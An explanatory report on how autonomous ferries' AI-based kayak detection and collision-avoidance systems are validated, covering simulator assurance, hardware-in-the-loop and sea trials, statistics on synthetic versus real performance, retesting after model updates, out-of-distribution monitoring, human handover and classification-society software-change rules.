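Most simulators for autonomous ships combine several models, some easier to check than others. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), for example, presents an open-source simulator that models the vessel's motion, simulates marine radar and renders a camera view.

Ship motion is the easiest to check because the output is a few numbers, such as position, speed and heading, and a real ship can perform the same turn or emergency stop for comparison. A sound motion model can still make other parts of the simulation unrealistic. ASVSim's model has three degrees of freedom, which in ship handling normally means moving forwards, sideways and turning. The simulated ship does not pitch or roll, so the horizon stays level unless another part of the simulator moves the camera. On a camera with 43 pixels per degree, a real pitch of 3 degrees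 would shift the horizon by about 130 pixels. *PyGemini* (2025) describes simulation software from NTNU that includes a separate model for tilting floating objects and moving them up and down.

Sensor output is harder to simulate, but physics still helps. PyGemini's lidar model traces each laser ray to the surface it hits and discards some of the returns according to their simulated strength. ASVSim creates its radar picture from simulated lidar points, blurring each one roughly as a radar would. The result may look like a radar screen, but a kayak can reflect laser light well and radar poorly, so a tester should check that the simulated radar doesn't show kayaks too clearly. Løvoll and colleagues avoided the problem by adding random errors to the other ship's true position.

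Simulated camera pictures are the hardest to trust when the system under test is a trained detector. A tester can list the quantities that matter for a braking ship, but nobody has such a list for a picture, because the detector may respond to any pattern in the pixels. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real data to differences in the objects' appearance, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. Rendered kayaks with unusually sharp edges could make the test too easy, while an unnatural water surface could make it too hard, and the score alone would not show which had happened.

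Some developers now produce the pictures with a generative model instead of calculating how light travels. *Neptune-X* (2025) describes one that generates maritime scenes for training detectors, with a particular focus on the boundary between an object and the water. Such a simulator is itself a trained model, so an assessor who relied on its pictures would have to assess it as well as the system under test.

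### What hardware-in-the-loop testing adds

A simulation on a developer's computer may also leave out the equipment that will run the software at sea. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, engineers connect the real control system to a simulator that takes the place of the ship. The control system sends its usual rudder and engine commands, and the simulator returns the signals that real equipment would produce.

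DNV's *HIL testing* explains that testers treat the control system as a black box, so the supplier keeps its code private. But they need a description of what the system should do and detailed knowledge of its inputs and outputs. They can then test how the system handles failures without risk to anyone, for instance by freezing the position signal or cutting off the radar mid-manoeuvre.

The method can also reveal delays that a test on the developer's computer would miss. Suppose the ferry's collision avoidance software reacts in 5 seconds on the developer's fast computer but takes 7 on the ship's own. If the ferry and kayak are approaching each other at 4 metres per second, the extra 2 seconds bring them 8 metres closer before braking starts.

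Real equipment normally has to run in real time, which limits the number of tests. At two minutes each, 6,000 encounters take 200 hours on one test bench, compared with 17 hours at the ten seconds assumed earlier. In its SEAOPS project, DNV ran a ship's control system on virtual hardware in the cloud, where many copies can run at once. That suits large searches for failures, but someone still has to repeat a sample of the runs on the real equipment to check the timing.

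DNV's usual process for certifying control systems requires tests on the hardware and software that will go on board, according to its *Alternative certification process for control and monitoring systems*. If that is impractical, the manufacturer can propose a plan that includes replica hardware and simulators. Some tests may have to wait until after installation, and DNV withholds the certificate until they are complete.

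DNV lists more than a dozen kinds of system that it has tested with hardware in the loop, including steering, cranes and blowout preventers, but no camera-based lookout. Engineers could test a detector this way by feeding rendered pictures into its real computer. This would test the detector's speed and its response to a failed camera, but the results for recognising kayaks would still depend on how realistic the pictures were.

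### How an assessor checks the simulator

DNV's main guidance on assuring simulators is DNV-RP-0513, *Assurance of simulation models* (2021). Its published scope sets out three activities. The user first works out how much confidence the application requires, given the risk. An assessor then compares the supplier's maturity with that level, and finally examines the model. The practice covers only first-principles models, which are built from known physical laws. DNV-RP-0510 covers data-driven models, so an image generator like Neptune-X falls outside RP-0513.

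DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations*, a set of slides, bases the required level on how bad the consequences are if the function fails and how uncertain it is that the model represents the relevant parts of reality.

| Uncertainty about the model | Minor | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

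A simple braking model has low uncertainty, so it needs level 3 if a mistake could kill a kayaker. If a surveyor rated the uncertainty about rendered fog as high, the same consequence would put the pictures in the "not trusted" cell. This seems right until someone has compared the pictures with real fog.

This table uses uncertainty where most risk tables use likelihood. Eisinger, Rostock and colleagues (2025) explain DNV's reasoning in *Modularized simulation to manage complex systems throughout the lifetime*. The danger is that the model's results mislead its user, above all into accepting a design that does not work in reality. They argue that nobody can estimate how likely this is, so they judge uncertainty from factors such as the model's size, complexity and novelty. Their argument is convincing for a new simulator, but when engineers have compared a single output, such as stopping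 distance, with many measurements, the comparisons show how often the model is wrong and by how much.

Under RP-0513, the developer first specifies the model's goal, intended uses, required accuracy and range of valid inputs, as well as how the model should warn users when an input is outside that range. The assessor then checks that the underlying concept is sound, that the software implements it correctly, and that the results match reality.

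The public material on RP-0513 contains no general error limit, and a useful one has to be based on the simulator's intended use. Suppose the ferry always stops at least 23 metres from a kayak in the simulated crossings, and the required minimum is 20. The simulator could then overstate that distance by up to 3 metres and the ferry would still meet the minimum. If the real ferry travels at most 1.2 metres farther than the simulated one in ten braking trials with winds of up to 8 metres per second, the simulator passes for those winds.

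It does not automatically pass for stronger winds. *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024), from the American classification society ABS, recommends validating a model in the conditions where it will be used, where possible. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so it is about three times as strong at 14 metres per second as at 8. If the whole error came from the wind and grew in proportion to its force, it would rise from 1.2 metres to about 3.7, which is over the limit.

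ABS also lists subjective checks. In one, based on the Turing test, people who know a system try to distinguish its output from the simulator's. This would not suit rendered pictures, because what matters is how the detector responds to them. A better check is to photograph a scene, render the same scene, and compare the detector's output for the two images. ABS warns that simulation results "are not a substitute for testing", although simulations can explore conditions that nobody can test in reality.

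### A score of 98% in synthetic fog and 85% in real fog

Developers often add fog to a clear picture with a formula that mixes the colour of each object with the grey of the fog:

foggy colour = t × clear colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 200 metres, a kayak 70 metres away keeps e^(−1.05), or 35%, of its contrast. The formula does not account for drops on the lens, drifting patches of thicker fog or the camera's own adjustment to dim light.

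Suppose a supplier tests its detector in 1,000 synthetic encounters in fog, and it finds the kayak in time in 980 of them, or 98%. In 20 real encounters in fog, it finds the kayak in time in 17, or 85%. If the true rate in real fog were 98%, three or more misses in 20 encounters would happen less than 1% of the time. Bad luck in a small sample is therefore an unlikely explanation, and an assessor may conclude that the synthetic score is almost certainly too high for the fog in the trial.

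The assessor should not conclude that the true rate is 85%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. The gap between synthetic and real fog could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 36 percentage points. Subtracting 13 points from the supplier's other synthetic scores would be unjustified, and the gap may be completely different for rain or glare.

Small real-world samples are much better for refuting a claim than for supporting one. If the supplier had claimed a 99% detection rate in fog, three misses in 20 would be strong evidence against it. But if the detector had found all 20 kayaks, the result would support only the claim that its miss rate is below 14%.

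The assessor also needs to know why the scores differ. To find out, the tester could recreate the 20 real encounters in the simulator, with the same kayaks, distances and measured visibility. If the detector misses the same three kayaks, the rendering may be adequate, and the original 1,000 encounters were probably too easy. If it finds all 20, the simulated images seem to lack whatever caused the real misses, and the assessor should disregard the 98% simulator score. The assessor should ask whether the supplier trained the detector on fog generated by the same program, because it may then have learned to detect objects in simulated fog but not in real fog.

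Synthetic fog is still useful for finding weaknesses. If the score drops sharply once visibility falls below 150 metres, the tester knows where to concentrate the real encounters.

### Studies of synthetic and real data

Recent maritime studies mostly measure how well synthetic data trains a detector. *Enhancing Ship Detection in Foggy Maritime Environments*, a University of Seoul study of ship detection from aircraft, reports that a detector trained on foggy data performed better overall in real fog. Showing that synthetic data can test a detector is harder, because the detector has to succeed or fail on the test images as it would at sea, while even unrealistic images can be useful for training.

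The clearest figures are for lidar. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) trained the same detector with and without pretraining on simulated lidar data, then tested both versions on real recordings from SeePerSea, a maritime dataset. The table gives average precision in per cent, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Real training data used | Without simulated data | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 38.1 |
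| 100% | 55.1 | 76.6 |

The simulated data helped a lot, but a detector trained on it and a tenth of the real recordings still did worse than one trained on all the real recordings alone. The researchers picked the version of each detector that did best in validation, then scored it on the official validation set. If both steps used the same recordings, all four figures may be somewhat too high.

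*Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025) reports an mAP50 of 0.89 on real camera images for a detector trained on both real and synthetic images. It did better than a baseline trained only on real images, but the researchers had also changed the detector's design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic data. They link some false alarms and misplaced bounding boxes near the horizon to differences between real and synthetic images. Errors there are worrying because distant ships first appear near the horizon.

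*Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes another test, which uses only synthetic pictures for training and real underwater pictures for evaluation. The researchers chose sea urchins as the target partly because their simple, rigid shape is easy to model. A good result for sea urchins would therefore be weak evidence about kayaks, whose outline changes with every paddle stroke.

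Sometimes nobody can measure the gap. *Synthetic-to-Real Domain Bridging for Single-View 3D Reconstruction of Ships for Maritime Monitoring* (2026) describes software, trained entirely on synthetic data, that builds a three-dimensional model of a ship from one picture. The models it builds from real pictures look realistic, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how accurate the models were because they had no true three-dimensional shapes to compare them with.

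### SAFEMATE and the ferry *Bastø VI*

The SAFEMATE project moved a system from the simulator to a working ferry. The Research Council of Norway funded the project, and its record, *SAFE Maritime Autonomous TEchnology*, lists a grant of 9.3 million kroner and a duration of 2021 to 2026. DNV's partners were the ferry company Torghatten Sør, two Kongsberg companies and NTNU. An earlier DNV project, SIMAROS, had demonstrated decision support on the same ferry.

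The system combines cameras around the ship with radar, AIS and other sensors. It warns of uncharted obstacles, suggests a route around them and shows both on a display. According to DNV, the system uses machine learning only to detect and classify objects, and conventional software with repeatable results calculates the route. This makes testing easier because engineers can check the route software separately by giving it known positions. Errors can still arise where the parts meet. For example, Kongsberg Maritime's product director, Børre Flaglien, says the system could combine camera and radar data wrongly and interpret one vessel as two, which could lead it to suggest a poor route.

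The partners tested the system with navigators in bridge simulators, which reproduce a ship's bridge with its controls and a view of the sea. The tests focused on how people and the system work together, and the testers could change a vessel's speed or position to see how the system responded. Bridge simulators suit this purpose well because a navigator's response to a warning depends on when it appears and whether they understand it, and slightly unrealistic waves on the screen should have little effect on either.

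The system ran aboard *Bastø VI* on the busy crossing between Moss and Horten, among commercial ships, ferries and leisure boats. It recorded hundreds of gigabytes of data a day, which the developers compared with what the navigators did. Engineers can investigate cases where the two disagree. They learn less from agreement, because a navigator and a camera can both miss a kayak that passes safely.

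Published accounts of SAFEMATE contain few results. The funder's final summary mentions the simulator experiments, the tests in service and a framework for assurance, and DNV adds that the project contributed to its AROS notations. Neither gives a detection rate, a number of false alarms or a measure of how much the navigators improved. The summary refers to conference papers, but the funder's record lists no publications. The project shows that such a system can operate on a ferry in regular service, but these accounts do not show whether it made the crossing safer.

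### What sea trials can and cannot stage

Sea trials provide the best evidence about what a simulator might get wrong, including light, spray, vibration and the water's effect on radar. They can also show how often the system raises false alarms over weeks of ordinary sailing.

The main limit on sea trials is danger. Testers cannot ethically send a swimmer into the path of an uncrewed ferry to see whether it stops, or switch off the radar while a tanker approaches at close range. Dummies and remotely controlled kayaks can replace people in some tests, though a dummy may look different on a thermal camera. For collision avoidance, the tester can feed the real ship the position of an imaginary one and watch how it turns. This tests the real rudder and engines safely, but not whether the cameras would have detected the other ship.

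Weather is the other limit, because testers cannot control it. If a route has 15 foggy mornings a year and the tester can arrange four encounters on each, collecting 60 encounters takes a year. Even if the system misses nothing, 60 encounters are only enough to support a claim that its miss rate is below about 5%. Vasanthan and colleagues add that trials may be too complex and expensive, and *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* concludes that real-life testing alone cannot make safe deployment feasible.

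Sea trials and simulation work best together. Testers can run the safe encounters both at sea and in the simulator, then use the differences to correct the simulator before simulating the dangerous ones. The simulator may still be wrong about those, because close agreement with sea trials at 200 metres in daylight does not ensure agreement at 20 metres in a storm.

### The tester and the navigator's responsibility

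Somebody has to decide whether all these results justify putting the ship into service. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that when software decides how to avoid collisions, testers "inherit" some of the navigator's operational responsibilities. On a conventional ship, the navigator makes those decisions as each situation arises. When software makes them, the navigator becomes a supervisor, and the tester has to judge beforehand whether the software will decide well. They say third-party testers of ship equipment did not have this burden before.

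This argument is persuasive as a description of the work. A tester who accepts a turn with five minutes to spare is making a judgement of seamanship that an officer used to make. If the tester judges badly, the error can affect every ship with that software rather than a single encounter. The argument is weaker as a statement about legal responsibility, because IMO's Code leaves the master responsible for the ship and the flag state responsible for approving it. The developer also knows far more about the software than a tester who sees only its behaviour.

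Testers cannot watch every simulated encounter, so a program scores most of them. Vasanthan and colleagues want people to examine the overall results, make spot checks and run individual tests based on past accidents, known problem areas and their own experience. Over time, this should teach testers what the system can and cannot do, and so how far to trust it.

The same process could make them trust the scores too much. Suppose the program passes 10,000 encounters, of which 20 were in fact unsafe. A tester who checks 100 at random has an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. The tester will most likely find all 100 scores correct and become more confident in them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe encounter, the tester would have to check about 1,400. At five minutes each, that is about three weeks' work.

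Experience only partly helps, because a tester who picks the encounters that would worry an officer may overlook ones that look easy but that the software handles badly. Testers can also be tempted to stop checking, as can officers who supervise automation. Testers have even less reason to stay alert, because a wrong score in a simulator doesn't cause a collision.

Vasanthan and colleagues recognise that testers need better methods and tools but do not test any. One sensible precaution would be to hide the program's score until the tester has reached a verdict, so that the score cannot influence it. The classification society could also check testers as it can check a search program, by planting known failures among the encounters they review. If a tester wrongly passes 6 of 20 planted failures, the society has measured a weakness in its approval process and should correct it before relying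 on that tester's other verdicts.

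## Updates, drift and monitoring after approval

Even a sound assessment applies only to the software version, sensors and conditions that were tested. DNV warned in 2023 that a single data point could invalidate a certificate, reasoning that AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds, whereas mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years. Whether the warning is right depends on what has changed.

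### Four kinds of change

| Case | What changes | What remains of the old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns in service | The model's weights, possibly after every picture | Very little, because the tested model no longer exists |
| The supplier replaces a frozen model | The weights, once, on a known date | Results for other parts of the ship, but not for perception |
| Conditions change around a frozen model | Traffic, light or weather | Results for each tested condition, but not the overall miss rate |
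| Someone changes a sensor | The pictures that the model receives | Only what the supplier can show still applies to the new pictures |

DNV's warning is literally true only of a system that learns in service. Showing that the ferry meets its limit of one miss in 2,000 encounters takes 6,000 encounters without a miss, or 600 days at ten a day. A detector that updated itself every night would have changed 600 times by then.

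Drift is a change in operating conditions or input data after approval that can make earlier test results invalid. In the earlier fog example, the miss rate rose by 71% when the same system moved to a route with twice as much fog. An engineer can calculate such a rise by reweighting the old results for each condition. But if people start using paddleboards on the route, there are no old results for them, and someone has to test the detector on paddleboards.

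Changing a camera can matter as much as changing the AI model. If an engineer replaces a camera that has a 60-degree view with one that spreads the same number of pixels over 90 degrees, a kayak 70 metres away covers as few pixels as it used to at 105 metres. The supplier would need either good results from the old camera at 105 metres or new trials.

A single new data point can also undermine the certificate of a frozen model, though most do not. If the ferry's detector misses a kayak right after 6,000 encounters without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 1,265. The detector is as good as it was before, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that it misses at most one in 2,000.

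### What to retest after retraining

A supplier that retrains a detector to find paddleboards also has to retest it on kayaks, buoys and ferries in every permitted condition, because retraining can affect how it handles every kind of object. The supplier should recheck the confidence threshold, since a score of 0.25 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.25 from the old one. It also needs to retest for false alarms, position errors and computing time on the ship's computer.

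The braking trials remain valid, and so do tests of the collision avoidance system if the perception system still meets its contract. A few complete encounters are worth repeating in case the contract is incomplete.

Recordings make much of this retesting practical. If the supplier kept the sensor data from its 6,000 encounters, it could replay them to the new model in about eight days, at two minutes each, instead of sailing for nearly two more years. But developers want to train the new model on recordings of the kayaks that the old one missed. Those recordings would no longer be a fair test, so the supplier should set aside some encounters that it never uses to train any version.

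Test recordings become less reliable as they are reused. Murray and colleagues list overfitting through extensive experiments as a problem. A supplier that tries 20 versions on the same recordings and keeps the best has probably selected partly for luck. They also list the problems of deciding whether to release the new model or keep the old one, and of detecting when a model needs retraining.

### Equal averages, different misses

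Suppose the old and new models each miss the kayak in 50 of the same 1,000 recorded encounters, but the old model detects it in 30 of the 50 that the new one misses.

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 920 | 30 |
| Old model misses | 30 | 20 |

Both models have a recall of 95%, yet their results differ in 60 encounters. The 30 kayaks that only the new model detects may have been far away and heading elsewhere, while the 30 it now misses may have been close ahead of the ferry. People also adapt to a system's weaknesses. An officer who knows that the old model is poor in rain keeps a better lookout in rain, but has no reason to expect misses from the new model in conditions where the old one worked.

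A paired comparison runs both models on the same encounters and examines each changed result, which shows the conditions in which their performance differs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 encounters took place in low sun, and these included 24 of the 30 kayaks that only the new model missed, 3 of the 30 that only the old model missed, and 5 that both missed. Retraining then made the detector much worse in low sun, where misses rose from 8 to 29, but improved it in ordinary light, where misses fell from 42 to 21 in the other 900 encounters.

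Chance is unlikely to explain the 24 to 3 split in low sun. If the models were equally good in that condition, each changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 20,000 times. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Across all 60 changed results the split is 30 to 30 and the test shows no difference, so a surveyor has to apply it to each condition separately. The surveyor should choose the conditions beforehand, because in a long list one or two will look worse by chance.

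Some results also change through ordinary variation in training, since two models trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights will disagree about some kayaks. The supplier could train such a pair and count their disagreements to estimate how many of the 60 changes need another explanation.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Tests before release cannot reveal what will change afterwards. Bureau Veritas defines monitoring as systematic and continuous tracking of a model's inputs, outputs and internal processes. Input monitoring usually aims to detect "out-of-distribution" data, which is unlike the data the model was trained on.

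One common monitoring tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Because it trains only on normal data, it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large rebuilding error is a sign that the input may differ from that data.

*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents ODDIT, a method for detecting ship motion that differs from the training data. One network predicts the vessel's speed, heading and other motion for each of the next 60 seconds, based on the previous 60. An autoencoder then checks whether the predicted states look normal. The warning threshold is the average error in training plus three standard deviations.

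They tested it in simulation on a cargo ship, a container ship, two underwater vehicles and a small uncrewed surface craft. They applied each kind of disturbance to three or four of the five vessels. For tests of position errors and currents, each vessel involved sailed 20 normal routes for training and 10 for testing, with a two-minute disturbance starting at a random moment. Other tests used zigzag manoeuvres with abnormally large rudder angles.

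The table shows two scores. The first is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal state gets a higher error than a randomly chosen normal one. The second is the share of normal states that cause no warning when the threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones.

| Disturbance | Abnormal state scores higher | Normal states without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Random position errors | 94.3–99.6% | 83.4–99.3% |
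| Rudder angles of 40 to 50 degrees | 91.9–99.2% | 64.7–97.0% |
| Current raised from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s | 99.9% or more | 99.7% or more |

Even a high score in the last column can mean many false warnings on a ship's bridge. With one check a second, 99% means warnings during 36 normal seconds of every hour, and 83.4% means warnings during about 600. The warnings would often come in clusters, so an officer would notice fewer separate alarms than that.

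Isaku and colleagues write that their threshold, set three standard deviations above the average error, favours catching abnormal states over avoiding false alarms. A threshold that high should normally do the opposite, because only an unusually large error exceeds it. For stronger currents, a simple measure of the difference between predicted and actual motion did about as well as the autoencoder.

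The study is good evidence that software can recognise some abnormal ship motion in a simulator, but the result doesn't extend to cameras, because a kayak that the detector misses does not change how the ferry moves. Isaku and colleagues cite road research that is closer to what a ferry needs, in which an autoencoder was combined with an object detector for emergency braking.

Even then, a monitor that scores whole pictures would be better at detecting unfamiliar conditions than unfamiliar boats. Fog or a wet lens changes most of a picture, but a kayak measuring 35 by 15 pixels fills only about 0.01% of a five-megapixel picture, so a strange-looking one hardly affects the score.

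### Near misses and disagreeing sensors

Complete misses are too rare to serve as a warning. At the ferry's limit of one in 2,000, a season with 1,500 kayaks produces 0.75 misses on average, so nobody could tell if the rate had doubled. Late detections are more informative. If the system normally first reports 30 kayaks a season at 70 to 90 metres, close to the required minimum, that number would usually vary by chance between about 19 and 41. A season with 60 would therefore show that something had changed, perhaps before any kayak was in danger.

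The log should include the distance at which the system first reported each object, along with the light, the weather, the software version and any emergency manoeuvre. The operator should also keep the pictures taken before each late report, so that engineers can see what the detector overlooked.

Another sensor can reveal kayaks that the camera never reported. Suppose that, within the lidar's range, the camera reports 95 kayaks, the lidar reports 80, and 76 appear in both lists. The camera found 76 of the lidar's 80, or 95%. If the two sensors miss kayaks independently, the estimated total is

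95 × 80 / 76 = 100

The lists contain 99 different kayaks, so there was probably one that neither sensor detected. The number missed would be higher if rain impaired both sensors, and a person also has to check that the lidar detected kayaks and not waves. The comparison is still useful because it can run all season without hired kayaks. AIS provides a similar check for larger vessels.

### Handing over to a human in time

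Monitoring could also change what must be proved for approval. At ESREL 2022, a European conference on safety and reliability, Murray and colleagues proposed basing approval on a human operator's ability to take control when the model is uncertain. If a handover was impossible, the ship would enter a minimum-risk state.

The idea is attractive because a ship could use an imperfect detector safely. How imperfect it may be depends on the monitor and the operator:

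remaining miss rate = m × (1 − f × h)

Here m is the detector's miss rate, f is the share of its misses that the monitor warns about in time, and h is the share of those warnings that the operator handles correctly. Suppose the detector misses one kayak in 400 and the operator handles 90% of warnings correctly. To meet the ferry's limit of one in 2,000, the monitor must warn in time about at least 89% of the misses. The supplier still has to collect enough misses to measure that share.

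Murray and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times, each time with random weights switched off. If the detector finds a kayak in 6 of 20 runs, the disagreement is a useful warning. If it misses the kayak in all 20, the runs agree and the water appears empty. The method therefore helps with doubtful detections but may give no warning of a complete miss. Murray and colleagues cite research on such methods but report no test of their own, and they call for extensive testing of whether models can identify their limits.

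The warning also has to arrive early. In the ferry example, the required distance was 70 metres because braking started within 5 seconds. If a person has to understand the situation first and takes r seconds to start braking, the distance becomes 4r + 50 metres. A person who takes 20 seconds needs 130 metres, and at that distance the kayak looks little more than half as large as it does at 70. Murray and colleagues ask for a "timely and effective" handover but do not specify a time. ODDIT predicts motion up to a minute ahead, but its published scores do not separate early warnings from late ones.

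Murray and colleagues want an alert because operators can't be relied on to stay attentive enough to know when to take over. But an alert can attract an operator's attention without helping them understand the situation. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that automation can bias decisions, and that people who are "out of the loop" can struggle to identify a problem in a complex system. The European Commission warns in its *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization* (2026) that crews may accept wrong information from AI on the bridge without question, or distrust the system and ignore valid warnings.

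False alarms make the operator more likely to distrust the monitor. Suppose the monitor calls the operator unnecessarily once every two hours, or 2,000 times in a year of 4,000 sailing hours. With 1,500 kayaks a year and a detector that misses one in 400, only about three calls a year would concern a kayak that the detector had missed, so an operator who dismissed every call would almost always be right.

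Handover to a person is much more convincing when conditions change slowly and instruments can measure them. If fog thickens over ten minutes, the system has time to call someone to the lookout, and that person can see why they were called. A surveyor could reasonably give credit for this kind of handover, but not for one that depends on the system noticing a kayak it has missed. When a warning leaves too little time for a person to respond, the ferry should slow down at once instead of waiting for an answer.

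### Rules in force for software changes

Classification societies already control software changes on ships in service, though their rules were written for conventional software. The main common rule is IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), or UR E22. Its current revision applies to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024 and is optional guidance for older ones. Polish Register of Shipping's *Computer Based Systems* (2024) is one society's mandatory version. For systems whose failure could endanger people, the ship or the environment, the process works as follows:

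1. Before a change, those responsible analyse its impact: how critical it is, what needs testing, and whether the society must approve it first.
2. The supplier tests the change in-house before installing it on the ship.
3. After installation, a test on board checks that the change works. A regression test checks for harm to functions that nobody expected it to affect.
4. The ship must be able to return to the previous software version if the change fails.
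5. A record states the purpose, the new version, the main findings of the impact analysis and the test results. The surveyor generally checks these records at the annual survey.

The owner is responsible for coordinating changes made in service unless it appoints someone else. The rule covers changes to configurable parameters, so adjusting a detector's confidence threshold should count as a change, as should installing new weights.

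This is a sound basis for updating a detector, but two of the steps work less well for a trained model. In ordinary software, the impact analysis can show that a new fuel alarm does not affect the steering, which limits the regression test. Retraining can change how a detector handles any kind of object, so the test can't be limited in the same way. The annual check may also come too late. If nobody asks for approval beforehand and a retrained detector misses one kayak in 100, the ferry could miss 15 in a season before a surveyor sees the records.

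How strictly the rule applies depends on what the camera does. IACS gives closed-circuit television as an example of its lowest category, whose systems classification societies do not normally verify, and puts steering control in the highest. A detector that steers an uncrewed ferry should therefore be in the highest category, but a supplier might argue for a lower one if the detector only advises an officer. The society can require a risk assessment to decide the category.

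The rule also excludes systems covered by statutory regulations, such as the navigation systems that SOLAS requires. A detector built into a ship's mandatory radar could therefore fall outside the rule. In a draft proposal for new IMO performance standards, the European Commission says that existing IMO standards do not address the quality of datasets or the design of AI models in such equipment, so certifiers must either refuse applications or approve them on inconsistent criteria. The Commission recognises that the way suppliers update AI creates risk, but its list of subjects for the new standards has no separate item on retesting after an update.

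### Plans for software-defined ships

Updates will become more frequent if shipbuilders succeed in building "software-defined vessels", which move core functions from dedicated hardware to software. HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering (HD KSOE), HD Hyundai's shipbuilding holding company, is developing a platform for them and signed a memorandum of understanding with DNV in September 2026. According to PortNews, the two will examine assurance for ships already delivered, including later software updates, and the arrangement should run to the end of 2030. They have worked together on verifying digital twins since 2022.

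The memorandum is a plan to develop methods and does not change what a shipowner has to do after an update today. According to MarineLink's *DNV, HD KSOE to Explore Software Defined Vessel Technologies* (2026), DNV intends to provide independent assurance of the platform, the work may include pilot projects, and the parties will explore approaches for delivered ships. Neither report mentions trained detectors, a regression test or an acceptance criterion.

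ABS has similar plans with the same company. MarineLink's *ABS, HD KSOE Collaborate for Digital Shipbuilding, Vessel Intelligence* (2026) describes a May memorandum on data exchange, autonomous systems and cybersecurity. In July, ABS's subsidiary ABS Consulting agreed to help HD KSOE set up a framework for software quality and verification (ABS, 2026). If ABS later classes a ship that uses the platform, it may have to judge work that its subsidiary helped to organise. A shipowner should therefore ask how the group keeps the two roles apart.
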